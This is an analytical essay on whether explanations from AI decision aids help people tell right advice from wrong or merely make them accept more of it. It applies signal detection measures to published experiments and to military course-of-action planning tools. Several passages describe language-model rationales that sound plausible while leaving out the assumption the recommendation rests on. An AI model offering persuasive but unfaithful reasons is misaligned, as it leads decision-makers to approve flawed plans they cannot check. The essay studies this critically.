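# Explanations that increase human reliance on AI regardless of correctness, and what this means for military decision aids

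## What an explanation is supposed to do for the person who decides

A decision aid is software that recommends a judgement or an action, which a person may accept or reject. Military writers usually call such software a decision-support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists identifying friendly and enemy forces, allocating supplies and generating plans among its current uses. Many aids also display an explanation, meaning anything presented as a reason for the recommendation, such as a highlighted patch of an image or several paragraphs of prose. The usual argument for explanations is that a person who can see the reasons will notice when the advice is bad. But reasons may also make people readier to accept whatever the aid recommends, good or bad, which is serious when the advice concerns where to send troops or what to strike.

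Planning shows the problem clearly, because planning staffs already compare candidate plans, called courses of action, and ask what each one rests on before the commander chooses. Software has begun to produce these plans. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) introduced COA-GPT, which puts excerpts of military doctrine and other expert knowledge into a language model's prompt and has the model propose courses of action. In July 2026 the US Army took the system, still experimental, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a platform for generating and comparing options that could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Staff at US Indo-Pacific Command had begun using AI tools in their annual Pacific Sentry exercise a year earlier, and Defense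 One (2025) reported that they were about to add Thunderforge, a project that uses modelling and simulation to assess courses of action.

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river before an enemy reserve reaches the far bank. A planning aid compares three courses of action and recommends the northern one. A staff officer finds three paragraphs of reasons under the recommendation: the northern road is the shortest, woodland hides most of the approach, and the bridge at the end of the road will carry the brigade's tanks. The explanation reads well, but nobody has inspected the bridge since the spring floods. The northern plan is the best of the three if the bridge holds, but if it doesn't, the column will halt in the open with the river in front of it.

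Planners would call a claim like the one about the bridge an assumption, which Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions* defines as a supposition about the present situation or future events that a staff treats as true, in the absence of facts, so that planning can continue. Staffs should record their assumptions and follow each one until they confirm or disprove it. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, likewise treats verifying and falsifying assumptions as part of the basis of operational planning, and warns against relying uncritically on AI that can imitate parts of that work. The aid's explanation presents the claim about the bridge as a reason for the plan, as confidently as it states the length of the road, when the claim should be on the list of things to check.

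### Four outcomes

The advice can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow it or not, so there are four possible outcomes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) sets them out in a diagram that applies directly to the ship's bridge.

| | The officer accepts the northern plan | The officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
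| The bridge holds (right advice) | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The bridge is unsafe (wrong advice) | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance, if the officer then finds a sound plan |

Reliance is following a recommendation. Overreliance is accepting one that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. When a recommendation is wrong, Vasconcelos and colleagues require the person to correct the error as well as reject it. Rejecting the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but an officer who rejects one of three courses of action may still pick a worse one.

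The grid also does not show what the officer would have done without the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter count that starts from the person's own first answer. Overreliance then means switching from a right answer after receiving wrong advice. Someone who keeps a wrong answer despite receiving right advice has relied on themselves incorrectly. Nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. An officer who favoured the northern road before opening the software has not followed the software's advice by choosing that road.

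Whether a recommendation is right is harder to judge in planning than in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the correct answer, because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one work. The fairest reading is that a recommendation is right if it is sound given the facts the staff could have established at the time, which here include the state of the bridge.

### Trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion

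In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See argue for distinguishing trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about an aid shape trust, which can lead to an intention to rely on the aid, but people act on that intention only if time, workload and effort allow. An officer may trust the planning aid but have no time to open it. A person may also have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A questionnaire that finds high trust among staff officers therefore doesn't measure how often they approve bad plans.

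Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, as opposed to overtrust or distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific, applying to the aid as a whole or to particular functions and moments. The staff officer needs the specific kind. An aid that is right four times in five deserves a good deal of trust on average, but the officer can't use that average to judge whether the aid is right about the bridge. For a single decision, trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the aid is in that case.

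According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996 for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people let the machine's output replace their own search for information and their own weighing of it. Later definitions often treat automation bias as a mistake by definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The older definition is more useful because it describes a way of working, which may or may not end badly. An officer who skips the engineers' report because the aid has already picked a route shows automation bias even if the bridge on that route holds.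 Dzindolet and colleagues grant that the shortcut will often be appropriate, which is presumably why people keep taking it.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error when relying on an aid ends badly. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the officer approves the northern plan without reading a report of flood damage. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Real accidents show both patterns. Dzindolet and colleagues describe the airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew entered part of a beacon's code and selected the first beacon the flight computer listed, which was at Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Explanations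 mostly affect errors of commission, because an aid that produces no alert also produces no reasons for the officer to examine.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

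Correcting one of these faults can worsen the other. Suppose the planning aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 flawed, and the officer, unable to tell which are which, accepts 80 per cent of each. The officer then approves 16 flawed plans and rejects 16 sound ones. After a course on the dangers of automation bias, the officer is warier but no more perceptive, and accepts only 60 per cent of each. Approvals of flawed plans fall from 16 to 12, but rejections of sound plans double to 32. The course changed the officer's acceptance threshold, meaning a general readiness to accept recommendations whatever their quality, but did not improve discrimination, which is how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones.

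Kahn and colleagues stress that automation bias and aversion to automation are distinct, so reducing one need not increase the other. Strong bias rules out strong aversion, but a person free of the bias need not be averse. Getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice reduces both errors. People who ask for explanations generally want this improvement, though they have not always wanted it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that older explainable AI techniques served narrow expert systems that were reliable but opaque, and that the aim was to get users to trust those systems. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists lack of interpretability among the causes of underreliance, along with distrust after past errors and an inflated view of one's own ability. Explanation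 was thus first meant to correct underreliance, and its advocates now also recommend it for overreliance. A single display is unlikely to do both without some care in the design.

### What the officer may see

The word "explanation" covers displays that have little in common. One kind highlights the parts of the input that most affected the aid's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute these highlights. The simplest is to delete or replace one word at a time and measure how much the output changes. Each word gets a score, and the aid highlights the words with the highest scores. The officer might see a line about the bridge's load rating highlighted in an intelligence summary. The highlight shows that the software was sensitive to that line, but not whether the line is true.

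An aid can also display similar cases, such as earlier river crossings, and leave the officer to judge whether they resemble this one in the ways that matter. It can display a rule, for example that it ranks a route higher if the bridge has a rating above 70 tonnes and the approach is shorter than 40 kilometres. Such a rule gives the officer a threshold and a fact to check against it. Or the aid can give a confidence figure, say 87 per cent. This is the least informative kind of reason, because it gives the officer grounds to accept the plan without explaining why the plan is good.

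The officer's three paragraphs are a rationale, which is an explanation written in prose, now usually by a language model. Rationales can include material that was not in the input. Sun distinguishes systems that choose the answer and then write the rationale, systems that write the rationale first and derive the answer from it, and systems that generate both together. The screen doesn't show the order, but it matters because reasons written after the recommendation cannot have produced it.

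Reasoning models add another display, the reasoning trace, which is a long run of intermediate text generated before the final answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the trace from its representation, the form in which the user sees it, and does not treat the trace as a faithful record of what the model computed. Palod and colleagues say that in commercial products, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself. They also consider a display that sets out arguments for and against the answer, which at least prompts the reader to consider the case against it.

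### Faithful, plausible, checkable

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the recommendation, and plausible if it sounds coherent and convincing. It can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the planning aid ranked the northern route first because its simulation rewarded speed and assumed the bridge would be usable, and a language model then wrote three paragraphs about woodland and surprise. The officer checks the map and finds the woodland. Everything in the rationale is true, but it omits the assumption about the bridge, which could make the plan fail if it is wrong.

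Prose from language models is especially prone to this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausibility, so the models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default. Faithfulness is much harder to establish because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to use indirect tests. Sun explains that when an explanation highlights words in the input, researchers remove those words and see whether the model's confidence drops, or keep only those words and see whether the answer stays the same. When the explanation is a written rationale, they may insert a word into the input that changes the answer and see whether the new rationale mentions it. Each test checks for one kind of dependence, and passing it doesn't guarantee that the explanation would pass the others.

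Faithfulness alone would not be enough for the officer, however. A faithful trace could run to forty pages and mention the bridge only on page 31. At that moment the officer needs a verifiable explanation, one that lets the reader check the recommendation with less work than solving the problem alone. "This plan requires the bridge to carry 70 tonnes; last inspection before the floods" would do, even if a separate program had written it with no access to the aid's workings. Faithfulness matters more to the engineer who has to find out why the aid keeps assuming that bridges will hold.

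### Informing and persuading

An explanation can make a person better at telling good advice from bad (improved discrimination), more willing to accept any advice (a shift in the acceptance threshold), or both. For example, the same explanation may include the fact that an officer ought to check and be written in an assured tone that makes checking seem unnecessary. Signal detection theory offers ways to measure the two effects separately.

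The hundred recommendations show how easily explanations that only persuade can be mistaken for explanations that inform. Without explanations, the officer accepted 64 of the 80 sound plans and 16 of the 20 flawed ones. Counting the rejection of a flawed plan as a right decision, that makes 68 right decisions. If explanations only persuade, and the officer accepts 95 per cent of all plans, right decisions rise to 77, but the officer also accepts 19 of the 20 flawed plans. If explanations inform, and the officer accepts 72 of the sound plans and only 6 of the flawed ones, right decisions rise to 86. A trial that counted only right decisions would show an improvement in both cases, because most of the aid's advice was already good.

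## How to measure whether an explanation informs or only persuades

To show whether an explanation informs or only persuades, a trial has to measure separately the share of right recommendations that people accept (H) and the share of wrong recommendations that they accept (F). In signal detection theory, these are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. F measures overreliance, and 100 per cent minus H measures underreliance.

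For the officer with the hundred plans, H and F both start at 80 per cent. The explanation that only persuades raises both to 95, while the one that informs raises H to 90 and lowers F to 30. The experimenter must know which recommendations are wrong to calculate F, and must include enough of them, since an aid that is right 95 times in a hundred gives only five wrong recommendations from which to estimate it.

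Military researchers split errors this way 25 years ago. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided, with help from a software detector, whether a soldier was hiding there. The probability of a mistake was 0.13 when the detector was right and 0.27 when it was wrong, a difference that an average over all the photographs would have hidden.

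### Figures that cannot separate the two

How often people agree with an aid is easy to report, but it is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, calculate that if an aid is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, final accuracy can lie anywhere between 33 and 100 per cent. For example, an aid might advise on twelve loan applications and be right about eight. Someone who accepts only those eight recommendations decides all twelve cases correctly. Someone who accepts the four wrong ones and four of the right ones agrees with the aid just as often but decides only four cases correctly.

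Accuracy alone also fails to show whether an explanation informs or only persuades. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time and people who accept half its recommendations at random, so that half their decisions are right. Two different explanations could each raise their accuracy to 60 per cent. With the first, people become cautious and accept only 30 per cent of recommendations, all of them correct. They therefore accept 43 per cent of the correct recommendations (H) and none of the wrong ones (F). With the second, people become compliant and accept 90 per cent of recommendations, rejecting only correct ones, so H is 86 per cent and F is 100 per cent. A trial that measured only accuracy would report the same ten-point gain for both explanations, even though a planning staff given the second would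 approve every flawed plan the aid produced.

Questionnaires measure behaviour even less directly. Sun found a correlation of only 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people accept advice could not provide H and F, because it yields one score for the whole aid, while H and F depend on which recommendations people accept. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and found no consensus on which behavioural measures to use. Anyone comparing trials will therefore often have to calculate H and F from the results the researchers published.

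Helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness, because people usually give them without knowing whether the advice was right. If an explanation convinces a reader of a wrong answer, the reader still has good reason to rate the explanation as helpful.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory turns H and F into one measure of discrimination and another of the acceptance threshold. The underlying picture is simple. Each recommendation leaves a person with some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations leave a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong recommendations seem sounder than some right ones. The person accepts whatever seems sound enough. Discrimination, d' (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression that right advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes. The threshold, c, is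 where the person sets the bar, relative to the midpoint between those averages. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to people taking advice from AI:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A share H of the curve lies below z(H). Half the curve lies below the mean, so z of 50 per cent is 0; z of 84 per cent is about 1, and z of 16 per cent is about −1. A d' of zero means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means they tend to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

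The officer begins with a d' of 0 and a c of −0.84. The explanation that only persuades leaves d' at 0 and moves c to −1.64. The explanation that informs raises d' to 1.81 and moves c to −0.38, so the officer also becomes somewhat harder to convince.

Subtracting F from H without the z function gives a gap that changes when only the threshold moves. A person with a d' of 1 and a neutral threshold accepts 69 per cent of right advice and 31 per cent of wrong advice, a gap of 38 points. If the same person lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the rates become 93 and 69 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 24 points, even though the person is as good as before at telling right advice from wrong.

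Berger and colleagues show in their model that taking more of an AI's advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. A low threshold is therefore not a fault in itself, and c has to be interpreted alongside the accuracy of both the AI and the person.

The formulas also assume that impressions of right and wrong advice vary equally. If they don't, a shift in the threshold can look like a small change in discrimination. Another problem is that z is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, and individual participants often reach these scores when they judge only a few cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases.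 With this correction, someone who accepts all four right recommendations scores 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent.

### What the two rates do to accuracy

Let p be the aid's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. When the choice is yes or no, people decide correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so their own accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). If an explanation changes H and F, then

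change in accuracy = p × (change in H) − (1 − p) × (change in F)

For the officer, p is 0.8. Persuasion adds 15 points to both H and F, so the gain is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15, or 9 points. Information adds 10 points to H and takes 50 from F, so the gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50, or 18 points. Right decisions therefore rise from 68 to 77 with persuasion and to 86 with information.

When H and F rise by the same amount, the formula reduces to (2p − 1) times that amount. Accuracy therefore improves if the aid is right more than half the time, stays the same if it is right exactly half the time, and falls if it is right less often. Almost any aid worth fielding is right more than half the time, so an explanation that only persuades will usually look like an improvement.

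In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report figures that can be used to check the formula. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations raised H from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent and F from 60.0 to 62.3. The formula predicts a gain of just under 3 points, and the measured gain was 2.9. They warn against interpreting this gain as better discrimination, because the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. By the formulas above, d' rises from about 0.27 to 0.35, a difference that chance could easily produce.

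Some of their participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the car's specifications, each with its own explanation. Compared with the bare advice, H rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent and F from 56.2 to 64.6 per cent. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points, even though people accepted more of the AI's errors. If the advice had been right only 40 per cent of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

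The formula needs care in planning, where a fall in F is worth less than in a yes-or-no task because rejecting a flawed plan does not guarantee choosing a sound one. It also treats approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one as equally bad, which few commanders would accept. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a more general method based on the decision's payoffs. It compares people's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It then separately measures the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to distinguish when to follow it. These correspond roughly to c and d'.

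### Starting from the person's own answer

H and F leave out what the person would have decided unaided. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures based on the stricter count, which starts from the person's first answer and includes only cases where the advice disagreed with it. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. An explanation that informs should raise at least one of these without lowering the other.

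In one experiment, 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the advice. Relative AI reliance was 38.9 per cent with the highlights and 29.6 per cent without them. Relative self-reliance was slightly lower with the highlights, at 69.5 per cent compared with 71.9, but that difference was well within chance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 with the highlights and 4.45 without, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on reliance.

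Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were not just following the AI more, since that would have lowered self-reliance significantly. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. If people had only become more willing to follow the AI, self-reliance should have fallen to about 63 per cent. The observed figure was higher, at 69.5 per cent, but the standard error was about 3 points.

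The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples switched to right advice more often than people who were shown which features had mattered to the AI. But they stuck to their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation. This looks much more like a lower threshold for accepting advice than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

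Results from this design can't be compared directly with H and F from trials in which people see the advice straight away. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets and found that, when people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice in 34 per cent of cases and wrong advice in 20 per cent. Those rates give a c of about +0.63, a strong tendency to reject, partly because the count excludes cases in which people already agreed with the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that people may also anchor on an answer they have already given. They add that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI's advice arrives. H and F suit an officer who sees the aid's plan first, while Schemmer's measures suit a staff that drafts its own plan before opening the software.

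### Exam answers with four kinds of explanation

The experiment by Palod and colleagues is a good example because they publish both rates for five different displays. They took hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates who would understand the vocabulary but could seldom solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct, earning 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each condition had 25 people.

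One group saw only the answer, another saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw text by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was told to write a one-sided rationale for the answer for one group and arguments for and against it for the other. In the table, d' and c are calculated from the published rates using the formulas above, and all other figures are percentages.

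| Shown with the answer | H | F | d' | c | Accepted overall | "False trust" | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 57.3 | 47.3 | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 | 64.5 | 41.9 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 | 66.0 | 43.9 | 83.0 |
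| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.54 | −0.19 | 57.3 | 40.9 | 72.4 |

People who saw arguments for and against accepted 57.3 per cent of answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation. H was 7 points higher and F 7 points lower, but an evaluation based on agreement would have shown no effect.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both displays lowered the threshold from −0.18 to about −0.4, which is consistent with "persuasive", but they also raised d', which is not consistent with "not informative". With the trace, H rose by almost 15 points while F stayed the same. If the trace had only persuaded, a threshold low enough to bring H to 75 per cent would have brought F to about 70 per cent, but F was 54. For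 the one-sided rationale, F would have been about 69 per cent, but it was 58. The trace even has a slightly higher d' than the arguments for and against.

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw arguments for and against than when they saw the answer alone. The summary of the trace had both effects too, by smaller margins, although the paper describes the arguments as the only display that did.

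Their worry still has some basis. The trace did not help people reject wrong answers, and an officer afraid of approving a bad plan would care more about that than about the rise in H. Arguments for and against gave the lowest F of any display. On these figures, though, the two displays differ mainly in how readily people accepted answers, and hardly at all in how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

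Each rate rests on about 100 judgements, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of up to ten points either way. For d' the margin is about 0.36, so the range is −0.20 to 0.52 for the answer alone, 0.21 to 0.94 for the trace, 0.08 to 0.80 for the one-sided rationale, and 0.18 to 0.90 for the arguments for and against. The trace's advantage over the answer alone is 0.41, but with a range of −0.09 to 0.92 there may be no real advantage. The same is true of the arguments for and against, whose advantage ranges from −0.13 to 0.89. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat every judgement as independent when each person supplied four to each rate. The experiment cannot show that traces inform people, but it gives no good grounds for saying that they don't, or for concluding that arguments for and against are the only display that works.

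The design also leaves it unclear whether people who saw both sides did better because they read objections or because they had more to read. DeepSeek V3 could write up to 250 words for the one-sided rationale, and up to 250 for each side of the argument. The objections could be quite generic. In the only example the researchers print, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone might make in such a calculation but doesn't identify any in the answer.

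Results also varied with whether participants thought they could solve the problem, which they reported before seeing the AI's answer. Those who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80 per cent of the time with no explanation, but only 64 per cent with the trace and 62 per cent with arguments for and against. Those who thought they might solve it given time were most accurate with arguments for and against, at 64 per cent, compared with 47 per cent with the answer alone. Among those who said they could not solve it, accuracy was highest with the trace, by a small margin. These subgroups are smaller still, so the pattern only weakly suggests that explanations can hinder people who are able to check the answer themselves.

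### Why "false trust" depends on the aid

The main measure in the experiment is "false trust", the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong:

false trust = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Because the formula includes p, false trust depends on the aid's accuracy as well as the reader's judgment. With the one-sided rationale, false trust was 44 per cent when half the AI's answers were right. If people accepted right and wrong answers each at the same rate as before, they would be no better at judging them, but false trust would fall to 16 per cent if the AI were right 80 per cent of the time and to 4 per cent if it were right 95 per cent of the time.

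False trust also cannot detect pure persuasion. When H and F are equal, it equals 1 − p however many answers people accept. It is 20 per cent both for the officer who approved 80 plans, 16 of them flawed, and for the officer who approved 95, 19 of them flawed. In the experiment, people with the one-sided rationale accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, yet their false trust was lower. All four explanations lowered it, although Palod and colleagues write in their discussion that only arguments for and against did. A commander could use false trust to estimate what share of approved plans are flawed, but only if the aid is as accurate in service as it was in the trial.

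### The explanation people liked best

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided rationale was rated highest, with 83 per cent of responses favourable, and the reasoning trace lowest, with 56.5 per cent. By d', the reasoning trace ranked first and the one-sided rationale third of the four. The differences in d' may be due to chance, but the ratings did not predict them.

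People accepted 87 per cent of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they called it unhelpful, but they judged answers correctly less often when they called the trace helpful (56 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent). The experiment can't show whether a helpful-looking trace persuaded people or whether they approved of the trace because they had already accepted the answer. However, the explanation people liked best could not have done what they credited it with, because DeepSeek V3 wrote it from the problem and the answer alone.

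## What happened when explanations were added to classifiers' advice

Most experiments on AI advice with explanations have used classifiers, programs that sort cases into a few categories, such as genuine and fake reviews. Researchers hoped that explanations would make people more selective. People would accept an answer if they saw that the classifier had relied on a telling sentence and reject it if they saw that it had relied on an irrelevant word, so H would rise and F would fall. By 2020 this hope looked well founded, because in several experiments people given an AI's advice and explanations decided more accurately than people working alone.

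Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, went back over those experiments and found a weakness they shared. The AI was more accurate than the people it advised, usually by a wide margin. Four of their examples, in percentages of correct decisions:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1 | 87.0 | 74.6 |
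| Spotting fake hotel reviews (another experiment) | 54.6 | 86.3 | 74.0 |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65 | 75 | 73 |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46 | 75 | 74 |

In every row, people would have done better by accepting all the advice without reading it. The early gains may have come from better judgement, but following the advice more often would have produced them too.

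*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, a limitation stated in the paper. Any increase in agreement with the advice therefore counted as an improvement.

### An AI no better than the people it advised

Bansal and colleagues proposed a harder test, complementary performance, in which a person and an AI must be more accurate together than either is alone. This is difficult when the AI is far better than its users, because they will rarely catch its mistakes. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant.

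Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. In two of the three tasks, participants decided whether a review, of a beer or of a book, was mainly positive or negative. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, or 84 per cent. In pilot tests, unaided people scored 87 per cent on the beer reviews and 85 per cent on the book reviews. Participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90 per cent on the reviews, which nobody could do by copying the AI. The third task was 20 logic questions of the kind used in US law school admissions tests, on which the AI scored 65 per cent and unaided people 67 per cent.

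One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence figure. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, in one of three forms:

- highlights on the words that favoured the recommended answer
- highlights in two colours, for the recommended answer and for the runner-up
- an "adaptive" display, which added the case for the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

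Software chose which words to highlight in the reviews, except in one group, where a researcher picked the phrases by hand. No software at the time could explain the logic questions sensibly, so a researcher wrote a sentence or two supporting each option, including the wrong ones.

On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure averaged 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone and 82 per cent for people alone. The teams also outperformed both on the other two tasks, a result known as complementary performance. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task. People who also saw highlights for the recommended answer averaged 88 per cent on the beer reviews, and hand-picked phrases did no better than those the software picked.

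Compared with people who saw only the confidence figure, people who saw reasons for the recommended answer were more accurate when the AI was right. They were less accurate when it was wrong, on both the beer reviews and the logic questions. Average accuracy can easily hide this. If explanations lead someone to accept one more of the 42 right recommendations and one more of the 8 wrong ones, their accuracy stays the same, but H rises by 2.4 percentage points and F by 12.5.

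Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness". However, they report no significance test for the split between correct and incorrect recommendations, and their book-review results contradict the conclusion. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its reasons were 5 per cent more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. This may be because most of the reviews the AI got wrong were ones that unaided people got right.

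The comparison was also demanding, because the confidence figure already gave good warning of errors. Seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews fell among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who worked alone on those 25 and accepted the AI's advice on the other 25 would have accepted only one error. The experiment therefore shows that explanations added little to a usable confidence figure, but not that they would add little to a recommendation given without one. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the classifier's raw confidence scores before they were usable, and a military aid may not provide figures that good.

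The adaptive display made people more sceptical when the AI was unsure. But 18 of the 25 low-confidence recommendations were right, so much of the extra doubt was about correct advice. Few participants seem to have used the explanations as intended. In a sample of their accounts, 29 people mentioned using the explanations to read faster, and only 17 to check the AI's reasoning.

To decide whether an aid should explain its advice, it is most useful to compare it with the same aid giving the same advice without explanations. Complementary performance, in which the human and the AI together outperform either alone, is not always the right standard. When law or policy requires a commander to approve a plan, the commander cannot hand the decision to the software, however accurate it is.

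### Defendants, incomes and patients

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues made that comparison in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). Two of them worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, though the tasks were civilian. They asked 300 online workers to judge 50 people each. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, with an AI that was right about 69 per cent of the time. The other half guessed whether people had a high income, with an AI that was right about 84 per cent of the time. Within each task, a third of the workers judged alone, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a rule, which was a short list of facts sufficient to produce that prediction almost regardless of the other facts.

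The AI's predictions made people more accurate at judging incomes, but adding the rule brought no significant further gain. Neither the predictions nor the rules made a detectable difference to accuracy on reoffending. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the rules did not measurably change that difference. The rules also did not make people follow the AI more often overall. Of the 200 people who had advice, 14 were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those had seen no rules.

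This fits poorly with the idea that explanations always persuade, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Alufaisan and colleagues deny that a lack of statistical power explains their result, but they chose their sample to detect a medium-sized effect. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised H and F by two to five points, and a change that small could have gone unnoticed in Alufaisan and colleagues' study.

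Alufaisan and colleagues also point out that without the group that saw predictions but no explanations, they would have wrongly concluded that explanations help. The same mistake is easy to make about a large trial with clinicians, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All of them saw AI predictions for some patients, and 226 also saw image-based explanations of those predictions.

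Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard AI with explanations. That figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it is weak evidence of what the explanations contributed. The researchers also built systematically biased AI models to test whether explanations would expose the bias. Predictions from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

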